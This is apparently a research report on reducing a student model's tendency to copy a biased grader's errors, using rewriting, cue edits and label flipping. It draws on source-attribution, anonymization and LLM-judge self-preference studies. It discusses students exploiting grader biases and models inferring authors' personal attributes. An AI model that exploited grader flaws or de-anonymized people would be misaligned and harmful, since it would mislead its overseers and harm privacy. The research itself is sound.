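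The main clinical experiment modifies vector representations of notes instead of rewriting their text. It takes the vector of a patient's earlier note and adds the change observed in a similar patient whose later note was written by a different caregiver. On notes from outside the hospital that supplied the training data, this raised precision in identifying medical conditions by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. It didn't help on notes from the original hospital, where the link between style and condition still held.

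In an experiment with restaurant reviews, the training reviews were selected so that mentioning the food was strongly correlated with the rating (0.72). A language model then rewrote each review as a more or less talkative customer might have written it. Accuracy on reviews without this correlation rose from 64% to 75%. Giving more weight to the rare combinations of food mention and rating raised it to only 68%, and asking the language model for extra examples with no further guidance lowered it to 62%. The rewriter imitated reviews with similar ratings, so the label influenced the wording of the copies. That was acceptable with correct labels, but if the labels came from a biased grader, the rewriting could add the grader's mistakes to the text.

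### Restyled news articles

The fake-news detector SheepDog gives its restyled copies no real-or-fake label and instead penalizes predictions that differ from the one for the original. Let $\tilde{y}$ be its prediction for an original article, and $\tilde{y}_R$ and $\tilde{y}_F$ its predictions for the copies in the style of a reliable and an unreliable outlet. The consistency loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{style}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\text{KL}(\tilde{y}_R, \tilde{y}) + \text{KL}(\tilde{y}_F, \tilde{y})\big],$$

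where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The choice of styles can affect how well the detector performs. Wu and colleagues compared four pairs of rewriting instructions. On the dataset of political news and hoaxes, SheepDog's F1 score on disguised articles was about 86 when the instruction for the unreliable style was "sensational" and about 77 when it was "emotionally triggering". These instructions seem almost interchangeable, and the choice between them made little difference on the other two datasets. They also tested a detector trained with a similar consistency loss on copies translated into another language and back. It scored only 62, perhaps because translation changes the style too little.

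AdStyle, a later method, searches for useful styles automatically. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) give a language model earlier rewriting instructions, each scored by how much it confused the current detector, and ask for a more confusing one. In each of ten rounds, the model proposes 30 instructions and the program picks three that confuse the detector, preserve meaning and differ from one another. The detector then trains on the restyled articles with their original labels and the ordinary loss. The search produces some instructions that few people would think of, such as "a haunting and macabre tone with a sense of impending horror and madness".

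Park and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake article as more suspicious than a random real one. On disguised political articles, an ordinary detector scored 0.85, SheepDog 0.90 and AdStyle 0.94. On celebrity gossip and Covid posts, AdStyle beat SheepDog by only about 0.01. The search depends heavily on the scores, since AdStyle's average on the political articles fell to 0.88 without them.

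AdStyle shows that a detector can learn to ignore style without a consistency loss, simply from copies with the same label.

### Finding the cues to edit

AdStyle still relies on the cue being some kind of style. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues more generally. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. One pattern might be "the hypothesis contains *never*". *UNMASK* then uses statistical tests to keep only the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

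A pattern can predict the label without the classifier using it, so UNMASK then uses cue edits to test whether the classifier relies on the pattern. One language model removes the pattern from a text without changing the correct label, and another checks the result. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern. In a manual check, 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label.

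On natural language inference data, the statistical tests selected ten patterns, of which BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern that combines "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. A developer who edited every pattern that predicts the labels would therefore waste effort on some that the student ignores, although a different student might use them.

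UNMASK uses its edits only to test the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava try to make a classifier less dependent on the patterns with several methods that rebalance or reweight the original examples. The best one raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65%, on inference pairs designed so that counting shared words fails. On a dataset of online comments, another method raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 59% to 72%, about as high as an earlier result that relied on hand-labelled groups. The paper doesn't test whether training on the cue edits would work better or worse.

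The search for patterns also works on preference data. In RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, it found that length, list items and other formatting predicted which answer was preferred, as did markdown headings for factual questions. The search misses cues that no short program can detect, and Ravuru and Srivastava include topic and style among these. For example, counting words like "certainly" would catch only some confident answers.

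### Who labels the edited copy?

In the experiments with cue edits, the original label could be copied because it was correct and the edit didn't affect it. A biased grader's original mark may be a mistake caused by the cue. The developer can copy that mark to the new version or have the grader mark the new version too.

In one example, the grader passes every right answer, 60% of wrong answers in a confident tone and 10% of wrong answers in a plain tone. Half the answers are confident, and the developer adds a copy of each answer in the opposite tone.

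| Marks on the copies | Wrong confident texts with a pass | Wrong plain texts with a pass |
|---|---|---|
| No copies added | 60% | 10% |
| Old mark copied | 35% | 35% |
| Grader marks the copy | 60% | 10% |

Half of the wrong confident texts are originals, with a pass rate of 60%. The other half are copies of plain originals, and if the developer gives each copy its original's mark, their pass rate is 10%. The average is 35%, and it is the same for the wrong plain texts. Tone therefore no longer predicts the mark, and a student that can tell which answers are wrong will learn to fail all of them. If the grader marks the copies instead, it repeats its mistakes, and the developer gets twice as much data with the same bias.

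So copying the marks has the same effect as removing the tone, and it fails in the same way when most wrong answers have a passing mark.

It isn't always necessary to copy every answer. If the developer makes copies of a randomly chosen share $r$ of the answers, the pass rate for wrong confident texts is

$$\frac{0.6 + 0.1r}{1 + r},$$

which falls below one half once $r$ exceeds 25%. As with incomplete rewrites, this is enough only for clear-cut answers.

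A consistency loss like SheepDog's weakens the link between tone and mark but doesn't fully break it. Suppose each answer has one copy in the opposite tone, only the original has a mark, and the penalty has the same weight as the loss on the marks. The student's best prediction is then a 39% chance of a pass for a wrong answer in a confident tone and 29% for one in a plain tone. Increasing the penalty's weight moves both predictions toward 35%.

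Both calculations assume that the student can't distinguish copies from originals. If it can distinguish them, it can infer the original tone of every text, since a plain copy must come from a confident original. It will then predict 60% for confident originals and their copies, and 10% for plain originals and their copies. These predictions fit the copied marks better than 35% does, and they also minimize the consistency loss. After deployment, when every answer is an original, the student will be as biased as the grader.

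A model may be able to tell which texts have been rewritten. In Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton's data, BERT could tell original reviews from revised ones with 77% accuracy, even though people had written both. A developer can reduce this risk by having the rewriter produce both the confident and the plain version and leaving the original out. The student could still infer the original tone if the rewriter leaves traces of it.

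### What two marks on the same answer reveal

Having the grader mark the copies is a bad way to get training labels but a good way to measure the bias. If the two versions of an answer differ only in tone, any systematic difference between their marks must come from tone. The size of the effect is

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{confident}) - P(\text{pass} \mid \text{plain}) = P(\text{only confident passes}) - P(\text{only plain passes}).$$

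For the grader above, this is 50 percentage points among wrong answers, zero among right ones and 25 overall. The developer can measure the overall figure without knowing which answers are right, a big advantage over measuring how well the text predicts the grader's errors. With 400 randomly chosen answers, the standard error would be about 2 points.

The subtraction is needed because a grader that sometimes gives the same text different marks will produce disagreements in both directions, and these cancel out on average. The grader shouldn't see the two versions side by side, since it might give them the same mark because they make the same claims. With human graders, the developer can randomly assign the versions to different people.

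The developer can also use the pairs to find marks to distrust, which are those that differ between the two versions of an answer. Suppose this grader is consistent and passes the confident version of every answer it would pass in a plain tone. Of the wrong answers, 10% then pass in both versions, 40% fail in both, and 50% pass only when confident. If the developer drops the answers with conflicting marks, 20% of the remaining wrong answers have a pass, compared with 35% if it copies the old marks. Dropping them also removes half of the wrong answers but none of the right ones, so a student trained on the rest will be too lenient on hard questions unless the developer adjusts the cutoff or the weights.

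Dropping conflicts works even better for the grader in the report's first example, who passes 60% of wrong confident answers and fails 60% of right hedged ones. Under the same consistency assumption, every answer that gets the same mark in both tones has the correct mark, so the developer loses 60% of the data but removes every error. Keeping the stricter of the two marks would instead fail 60% of the right answers.

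Comparing the grader's marks across two tones cannot detect an error that the grader makes in both, such as a mistaken belief about bread. The edit also has to leave the claim unchanged. Changing "will" to "might" weakens the claim, so a careful grader may have a good reason to change the mark.

### Why flipping the label needs a trusted labeller

Content edits can change the correct label, so the copy needs a new one. The simplest solution is to reverse the old label. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, did this for film and book reviews. Their program finds words that seem to determine the sentiment, replaces them with antonyms and assigns the opposite label. "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes a positive review with "interesting" in place of "boring", so "free" no longer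 predicts a negative review. The extra data raised a simple classifier's accuracy on human-written content edits by 12 to 25 points. *SALAD* (2025) uses a language model to write the counterfactual texts and trains a classifier to separate each one from its original.

Reversing the label works only if the old label was right and the edit changed whether the answer is true. A biased grader's label may be wrong, though errors caused by tone do less damage than one might expect. Suppose a program negates the main claim of every answer to a yes-or-no question, keeps the tone and reverses the grader's mark. Half of the wrong confident texts are then originals, 60% of which have a pass. The other half are altered versions of right answers, which all have a fail because the grader passed every one of those right answers. The pass rate for wrong confident texts is therefore 30%, so a student model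 that can tell right answers from wrong ones will fail them even though the tone is still visible.

Reversal does not correct a grader's errors about the content. If the grader passes every answer that recommends the fridge and fails every answer that advises against it, reversal turns a false answer with a pass into a true answer with a fail, and vice versa. All the new examples repeat the grader's mistake, and the student also learns from them that whether an answer recommends the fridge decides its mark.

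Reversing the label fails more often on open questions. An edit to a right answer usually makes it wrong, so the reversed label is correct, but an edited wrong answer is usually still wrong. For example, if the grader failed "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and the editor replaces it with "Melbourne", reversing the label would pass another wrong answer.

Even a capable language model may fail to flip the label when prompted to. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five open language models write content edits for three standard datasets and asked 90 people to label samples of them. On the inference task, every edit participants checked had changed the label. On film reviews, only 42–73% had, depending on the model and prompting method, so automatically reversing the labels would have mislabelled at least a quarter of the copies. Some of the edits were ambiguous,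 and the participants agreed only moderately with one another.

Using another AI model as the judge didn't solve this. Even with the best choice of judge, the estimated share of successful flips differed from the participants' figure by 23 percentage points on average. The most reliable judges came from a different model family than the editor and hadn't been specially trained on the dataset. Judges with that training classified ordinary examples better but recognized flips less reliably. Wang and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the labels. The models they tested are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do much better on film reviews. But a supervisor still can't be relied on to grade edited answers when it can't reliably grade the originals.

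A trusted labeller is therefore necessary. On hard questions, the labeller must be an expert, a computation or some other check that doesn't depend on the grader's judgment. The cost limits how many content edits a developer can use. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid 65 cents per revision, about $10,800 in total, even though any fluent reader could judge their texts.

The way an example is edited can determine its label. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses this in Crome, a method for training reward models on pairs of answers. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of them. The label records which version should be better. Crome also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer addresses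 the new question, so the tie is correct whatever the original annotators thought of the answers, and a model that still scores the longer one higher is wrong. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose by up to 5.4 points, with gains of up to 13 points on safety and 7 on reasoning.

When the supervisor is weak, making answers worse is more useful than improving them. An editor can insert a false step into a proof without knowing whether the rest is sound, and the result will rarely be better than the original. Improving a proof requires knowledge that the supervisor lacks. But if the developer uses only damaged copies, the edited version is always the worse one, and the student may learn to recognize editing instead of errors. One way to prevent this is to have the model that damages the answers also reword the undamaged ones.

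## How much of the signal survives a rewrite?

Rewriting every input and adding restyled copies both work only if the student can't infer the original cue from the new text. The best measurements of this come from source attribution experiments, in which researchers rewrite texts from several sources and test whether a classifier can still identify the source. This is a demanding test for a rewriter, because any habit of wording, layout or content can reveal the source. It is also directly relevant when a grader is lenient toward one company's model, since the source is then the cue.

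### Naming the chatbot

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 answers from each to identify which chat model wrote an answer, and tested it on the rest. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They then had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers, translate them into Chinese or summarize each in one paragraph, and trained a new classifier on each version.

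| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | Bits about the source, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.8% | 2.13 |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% | 1.73 |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% | 1.75 |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% | 0.50 |
| Original words without punctuation or markup | 95.1% | 1.94 |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 1.60 |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% | 0.14 |
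| Layout only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% | 0.94 |

The last column extends the earlier accuracy-to-bits formula to five equally common sources. There are $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits to learn, and a wrong guess leaves up to 2 bits of uncertainty about which of the other four models wrote the answer. For a classifier with accuracy $a$,

$$I \ge \log_2 5 - H(a) - 2(1-a).$$

Paraphrasing therefore left at least 1.73 of the 2.32 bits. Translation left about as much, even though it replaced nearly every English word.

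The lower half of the table helps explain why. Word choice is almost enough to identify the model, even with the words in random order. Words and phrases typical of ChatGPT included "certainly" and "overall", while those typical of Claude included "according to" and "based on". Layout alone is also enough to identify the model almost three times in four, so a rewriter that replaces a model's typical words but keeps its headings and bullet points leaves a strong signal in place.

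Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that the meaning of an answer identifies its author more than the exact wording does. This is plausible, but their prompts asked GPT-4o mini only to keep the meaning and did not ask it to change the layout, so some of the surviving signal may have been layout.

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing and the removal of surface features separately, using eight newer models' answers to 799 prompts. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash. A language model fully paraphrased each answer for the first test. For the second, fixed rules cut words from the start and end of each answer and removed formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emojis. The table shows how often a simple classifier identified the right model from different kinds of features,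 where chance is 12.5%.

| Version | All features | Layout and structure | Words and character strings | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 52.4% | 80.1% | 66.0% |
| Stripped by rule | 67.0% | 25.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% |
| Paraphrased | 71.9% | 48.1% | 68.2% | 57.8% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped | 55.9% | 23.1% | 53.9% | 41.9% |

The paraphrase barely affected layout and structure, from which the classifier still identified the model 48% of the time. Stripping roughly halved that figure but left most of the characteristic vocabulary. Doing both hid the source better than doing either alone, so a developer who paraphrases should also strip the result by rule, which takes almost no extra effort. Even then, the classifier was right more than four times as often as chance. These accuracies aren't directly comparable with those of Sun and colleagues, who had far more training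 data and a stronger classifier.

A source is easier to recognize when its answer can be compared with other answers to the same question. Modarres and colleagues took the embedding of each answer (a vector that represents its meaning) and subtracted the average embedding of all eight models' answers to that prompt, which leaves what is distinctive about each answer. Accuracy from embeddings rose from 66.0% to 83.8% on the originals, and from 41.9% to 59.4% on the text that had gone through both treatments. Datasets for training graders often contain several answers to each question, so a student that compares two answers at a time has part of this advantage.

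### Telling two collections of web pages apart

Rewriting can remove much more of the signal when the sources differ mainly on the surface. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) examines C4 and FineWeb, two large collections of web pages used to train language models. Both come from the same public web archive, but their creators extracted and filtered the text differently. Two machine learning researchers who studied samples from each correctly identified the source of new texts only 63% of the time. A small language model trained for the task was correct 87.4% of the time.

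Mansour and Heckel had GPT-4o mini rewrite both collections with three prompts, each allowing more change than the last, and retrained the classifier each time. They also tested two simpler treatments of the original text. With two equally common sources, the source label carries one bit of information.

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | Bits about the source, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 87.4% | 0.45 |
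| Rewritten sentence by sentence, keeping the format | 83.2% | 0.35 |
| Rewritten freely | 79.5% | 0.27 |
| Rewritten freely, avoiding most formatting | 66.0% | 0.08 |
| Original words, formatting stripped by rule | 72.4% | 0.15 |
| Word counts only | 63.5% | 0.05 |

Rewording alone helped only moderately. The largest drop came when the prompt also told the rewriter to avoid line breaks, lists and other formatting unless they made the text easier to read. As with the chatbots, rewording and removing formatting together did more than either alone.

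The prompt that discouraged formatting also shortened the texts. The average C4 text went from 425 to 371 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the average FineWeb text from 621 to 489. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from lost content. FineWeb texts were still about a third longer than C4 texts, so length may be part of the signal that remained.

C4 and FineWeb contain similar material, which is probably why the rewriter could hide so much without discarding most of the text. When Mansour and Heckel sorted samples into 13 subject categories, the two collections had similar mixes. This is encouraging for the case of a grader who is lenient toward bold type and numbered points, since those cues are also mostly layout.

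Weak traces can add up. In a related test with three collections of original web text, Mansour and Heckel joined several texts from the same collection into one long input. Accuracy at identifying the collection rose to 95%, about 10 points higher than for single texts of similar length. If a developer puts several rewritten answers from one source into the same training example, the student may be able to identify the source even if it couldn't do so from any single answer.

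### Why a rewrite hides some authors better than others

Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025), in *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, looked at individual authors instead of averages. For each of 25 people who wrote Yelp reviews, film reviews or blog posts, they trained a BERT classifier to recognize that person's writing. They then prompted GPT-4 and a small Llama model to paraphrase the test texts to hide the author. The classifiers' average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 94 to 63 after GPT-4's rewrites and to 50 after the Llama model's.

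Few of the authors were close to the average of 63. GPT-4's paraphrases lowered the score by less than 20 points for 14 authors and by 70 points or more for 6. One film reviewer's score fell from 99 to 1, while another's stayed at 98.

Shokri and colleagues suspected that a generic paraphrase changes some writing habits more than others, and that different habits give different authors away. They identified each author's most revealing feature, such as dashes, exclamation marks or the word "example", and told the rewriter to use it more or less often. GPT-4 made the requested change for 22 of the 25 authors, but this gave little extra protection. BERT's average score fell from 50 to 48 on Yelp reviews and from 67 to 61 on film reviews, and protection did not improve consistently on blog posts.

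Changing a single habit may not be enough to disguise a writer. One film reviewer's most revealing feature was the use of single quotation marks. GPT-4 reduced them as asked, but BERT's score rose from 98 to 100. The reviewer presumably had other recognizable habits or wrote about recognizable subjects. A developer who finds that a probe relies on one feature should therefore expect it to rely on others once that feature is removed.

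*Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* found similar differences between groups. Its classifiers used the titles and abstracts of computational linguistics papers to predict whether the authors' background was American, British, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Language models rewrote the abstracts using three prompts, which the paper presents as increasingly strong: proofread the text, rewrite it to the standard of a high-quality publication, and correct its grammar, spelling and phrasing. The paper reports only averages across the prompts, so the results don't show how much the strength of the rewrite matters.

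On papers published up to 2015, one classifier's F1 score fell from 73 to 46 when GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, and to 37 when Gemma 3 did. Across all periods, rewriters and classifiers, F1 scores were between 60 and 73 before the rewrite and between 34 and 57 after it. With GPT-4o and the older papers, the share of British abstracts that the classifier recognized fell from 56% to 11%. The share of Chinese abstracts it recognized fell from 92% to 53%, but 92% of the abstracts it labeled Chinese were correct, compared with 84% before the rewrite.

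This resembles the patchy rewriters described earlier. Suppose a grader's errors depended on whether an abstract's authors were Chinese, with the same error rates as in the earlier worked example. In that example, a student copies the grader's mistake on a clearly wrong answer if it assigns the cue a probability above 80%. About half of the abstracts by Chinese authors would still be recognizable after rewriting, with an average reliability above 80%. Subject matter, which the prompts told the rewriters to preserve, may be part of what made them recognizable.

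Both studies trained their classifiers only on original text. A low score after rewriting is therefore weak evidence that the signal disappeared, although a high score is good evidence that it survived. A reviewer whose score fell from 99 to 1 may have become anonymous, or the rewriting may only have given their reviews a style the classifier had never seen. Khan and colleagues' classifier partly recovered when they retrained it on rewritten reviews.

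The same problem affects a test by van Nuenen, who tried to match rewritten personal stories to their originals by finding the closest of 300 stories in style. This worked 14.3% of the time for GPT-5.4's rewrites, which were the easiest to match, compared with 0.3% for random matching. The low success rate may overstate how well rewriting anonymizes the stories. The language models shifted all the stories toward the same register, so a rewrite can end up closer to somebody else's original even if the differences between authors survive. A matching method that corrected for the shift might do considerably better.

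### When opinion gives the author away

The rewrites discussed so far left the content mostly unchanged, but content can also identify an author. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) shows this for AI judges, which often prefer their own answers to other models' answers. The judges compared two answers to a multiple-choice question about a long passage. Each answer gave an option and a short reason. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

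Another language model first replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognizing their own answers and chose the correct answer more often. In a follow-up with four more judges, accuracy on these cases rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. Three of the four had started below 30%. The swaps had much less effect on judges comparing two other models' answers, and human raters saw no difference in quality, so the improvement probably didn't come from making the judge's answer worse.

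Small changes in style help, but removing the difference in style altogether had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng tried this by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. The judges then recognized their own answers more often than before any changes, and were more likely to prefer those answers when they were wrong.

Mahbub and Feng explain this by shared belief. When both answers have the same style, the judge can still identify its own answer because it agrees with it. They tested this by having the judge write a reason for the other model's option, and the other model write one for the judge's option. The three stronger judges then chose the other model's correct option more often. Style therefore had its own effect, even when it conflicted with the judge's original opinion.

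Some of the measured self-preference may not involve recognizing an author. A judge that got a question wrong will tend to favor a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for this by measuring how often judges choose other models' wrong answers to questions the judges also got wrong. In reproductions of four well-known studies, this tendency accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. This is consistent with the result for paraphrased answers, where the judge seems to choose whichever answer it agrees with. It doesn't easily explain why replacing two words makes a difference, since the question and the judge's opinion stay the same.

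These results all concern judging rather than training. Mahbub and Feng changed the answers before grading, not between grading and training. Swapping words at that stage might give the student better labels, but it would do little to hide the source from the student. The judges had no training in recognizing their own answers, which may be why swapping in two synonyms was enough to make them less accurate. A trained classifier is more robust. When Modarres and colleagues paraphrased about a third of the sentences in each answer, their classifier still identified which of eight models had written it 77.9% of the time.

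### Surface and content

Across these experiments, rewording mostly removes surface cues, such as favorite phrases, and stripping the layout removes another large part of the signal. An author's choice of what to write about tends to survive until the rewriter cuts content.

Suppose two models both correctly say that bread goes stale sooner in the fridge, and one of them always adds that freezing keeps it fresh. A normalizer might turn that model's answer into "Starch hardens faster in the cold. Bread goes stale sooner in the fridge. Freezing keeps bread fresh." The wording is plain and there is no formatting, but the third sentence still reveals which model wrote the answer, and a rewriter that keeps every claim can't remove it.

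Real models have such habits. Sun and colleagues had language models describe how ChatGPT's and Claude's answers differ. According to the descriptions, ChatGPT's answers include background, examples and detailed explanations, while Claude's focus on a few key points. A faithful paraphrase preserves this difference, but a one-paragraph summary removes much of it.

Summarizing answers hid their source far better than paraphrasing them did. When Sun and colleagues tested four open-weight models, a classifier identified the right model 96.3% of the time from normal answers, 92.2% from paraphrases of those answers, and only 57.5% from summaries. The summaries' shorter length doesn't fully explain the drop, because the classifier was still right 93.0% of the time when the models were asked to answer in a single paragraph of at most 100 words.

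Summarizing shortens and rewords the text, removes the layout and drops content, so the low score afterwards doesn't isolate how much of the signal was in the content. Modarres and colleagues reduced accuracy from 81% to 56% by paraphrasing and stripping, which leave most of the content in place. Even so, summarizing seems to have removed a larger share of the signal, though not all of it. After summarizing, the classifier still picked the right model out of five 58% of the time, perhaps because the models differ in which points they treat as important.

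Paraphrasing answers and stripping their formatting may be enough to remove the cue when a grader is lenient toward numbered lists. But if the grader is lenient toward answers with a lot of background, the rewriter would have to delete the background.

### Finding a source and copying a grader's mistakes

These probes were trained specifically to identify the source, using the correct source for every training text. A student gets only the grader's marks, and it learns about the source only to the extent that this helps it predict those marks.

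In the earlier worked example, a probe trained on the tone of each answer gets one bit about tone per example. A student trained on the marks gets about 0.11 bits, even if it already knows which answers are right, so it needs roughly nine times as many examples to get the same information. Sun and colleagues' classifier had 10,000 answers from each model, and Mansour and Heckel's had hundreds of thousands of texts from each collection. With a much smaller set of graded answers, a student might never learn to use a signal that these classifiers found easily.

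A source probe can also pick up signals unrelated to the grader's errors. For example, it might recognize Claude's text by its frequent use of "based on", when the grader's error is leniency toward a confident tone. A score of 91% at naming the source therefore doesn't mean that tone is equally easy to recover.

On the other hand, a student can learn to copy the grader's mistakes from a feature that correlates with them, even if it can't identify the source. A student that has read a lot of AI-written text in pretraining may also need fewer examples than a probe to recognize a model's style, and a stronger classifier can find more cues in the same text.

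The source figures matter most when the source itself is the cue. Suppose a grader is lenient toward one company's model, with the same error rates as in the worked example, so that the 80% threshold applies again. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 91.4% accurate on paraphrases. If its probabilities are accurate, its average confidence in its best guess is also 91.4%, which means it must be more than 80% sure of its guess for at least 57% of the answers. Paraphrasing alone would then leave many of the grader's mistakes predictable to a student that recognized the models as well as the classifier did.

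After Mansour and Heckel's freest rewrite, a classifier could still tell two sources apart with 66.0% accuracy. An average this low doesn't show how evenly the remaining signal is spread across texts. The classifier might be 66% confident about every text, or just over 80% confident about half of them and close to guessing on the rest. None of these papers reports how confident its classifiers were on individual texts.

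## Can a stronger student recover what a weaker rewriter tried to remove?

The student may be more capable than the rewriter as well as the supervisor. A developer might choose a small rewriter because it is cheap enough to run on the whole dataset, or because nobody yet trusts the larger model to leave the meaning of the answers alone. There is a short argument that such a rewriter will fail:

1. A rewriter removes only the cues it notices.
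2. A stronger model notices more cues.
3. Training rewards a student for using any feature that predicts the marks.
4. So a stronger student will find the cues that the rewriter missed and use them to reproduce the grader's mistakes.

If this is right, rewriting becomes less useful as students improve, and it fails in the cases it is meant for.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose every confident answer contains six small signs of confidence, and the rewriter removes each one with 90% probability. A student that recognizes half of the surviving signs will spot at least one in 26% of the confident answers, while a student that recognizes 95% of them will spot at least one in 45% of those answers. With the grader from the earlier worked example, which passes most wrong answers that sound confident, the weaker student misjudges 6.6% of all answers and the stronger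 one 11.3%, although both trained on the same rewritten text. If the rewriter removes 98% of the signs, the stronger student misjudges only 2.7%. The example assumes that all signs are equally hard to recognize. In practice, the rewriter will tend to miss subtle signs that a weak student would also miss, so the difference between the two students could be larger.

### Do stronger models notice more?

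An early warning about removed cues came from an experiment with no difference in capability. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small network to predict the sentiment of tweets without encoding the author's race. A second network, the adversary, tried to predict race from the first network's internal representation of each tweet, and they trained the first network to make it fail. The adversary was right 49.0% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so by this measure the removal worked perfectly.

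Elazar and Goldberg then froze the representation and trained a new classifier on it, with the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets. It predicted race with 56.0% accuracy, or 63.1% when the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. Without any adversary, the accuracies were 64.5% and 71.5%, so adversarial training had removed part of the signal. Larger adversaries didn't reliably help. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the 56.0% to 54.8%.

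The first network had learned to defeat one opponent, so that opponent's score was weak evidence of what other opponents could find. The same can happen when a developer tunes a rewriter against a single probe. But the experiment tested vectors inside a network, not rewritten text, and an accuracy of 56% shows only that at least about 0.01 bits of signal remained.

People who rewrite text by hand to hide a personal attribute often miss the words that reveal it. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants' rewrites of short texts blocked inference of the attribute for 28% of the texts, compared with 50% for ChatGPT's. For example, one participant had to hide the author's education in a text that began "MBA felt right", but deleted "career-wise" and left "MBA" in.

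The best measurements of weak rewriters against strong readers come from research on anonymization. Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025) used GPT-4o to run a loop in which one model guesses personal attributes from a text and another edits the text to prevent the guess. They then trained Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate both roles, and called the result SEAL (*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*). *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) starts from the same imitation step and adds a reinforcement learning stage that doesn't use GPT-4o. In that stage, the 8B rewriter produces several versions of a text, and a frozen 8B copy scores each one by how confidently it can still guess the attributes and how much of the meaning is left.

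Both papers report tests on the same comments by invented people and on a harder set in which the personal information is spread through the story instead of concentrated in a few words. The table shows how often an attacker guessed the attributes correctly.

| Rewriter | Attacker in the test | Ordinary comments | Harder texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 family | 62.5% | 84.6% |
| Dipper, an 11B paraphraser | GPT-4 family | 55.5% | 74.9% |
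| GPT-4o | GPT-4 family | 43.4% | 56.8% |
| SEAL (8B), one round | GPT-4 family | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| SEAL (8B), three rounds | GPT-4 family | 26.3% | 50.5% |
| None | GLM-5 | 62.0% | 78.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, five rounds | GLM-5 | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| GRASP (8B), most private round | GLM-5 | 19.5% | 33.2% |

The size of the rewriter explains little of this. The 11B paraphraser hid almost nothing because its makers had trained it only to reword text. Given the comment "Debugging life like it's faulty code!", it replaced "code" with "program", which still suggests a software developer. The two 8B models trained for the task did better than much more capable general models, although SEAL needed a second round to overtake GPT-4o on the harder texts. Size did matter among models with the same training. Kim and colleagues found that 3B and 4B versions of SEAL stopped improving after fewer rounds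 than the 8B versions.

SEAL's test doesn't address the capability gap, because its attacker was not clearly stronger than GPT-4o, whose guesses had shaped the training data. (The paper lists the attacker as GPT-4 in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another.) GRASP's test comes much closer, because its rewriter had trained only against an 8B attacker but still hid most attributes from GLM-5, which is far more capable in general.

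However, GLM-5 may not be much better at this task. It correctly guessed 78.1% of the attributes on the unmodified harder texts, while the older attacker in Kim and colleagues' test guessed 84.6%. The two papers may have scored guesses a little differently, but these results don't suggest that GLM-5 was the better attacker. Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025) also found in *AgentStealth* that a small model can learn to infer nearly as much as a large one. Training on examples of successful attacks raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on their original texts from about 50% to about 65%, roughly the same as the far larger DeepSeek-V3.

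Rewriting ability followed the same pattern. Using an earlier version of the guess-and-edit loop, Shao and colleagues made the attacker's top guess wrong for 56.7% of attributes when the 8B model did the editing, and for 65.7% when DeepSeek-V3 did. Their own training raised the 8B model's rate to 63.7%.

So two models of very different sizes can differ only slightly in how well they detect coarse attributes such as age and occupation, but this may not hold for every cue. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy in identifying the account behind a Reddit comment almost doubled between two Claude models released less than two months apart. For a lenient grader, detecting a confident tone is probably more like detecting a coarse attribute, while recognizing a favored source is more like identifying an account.

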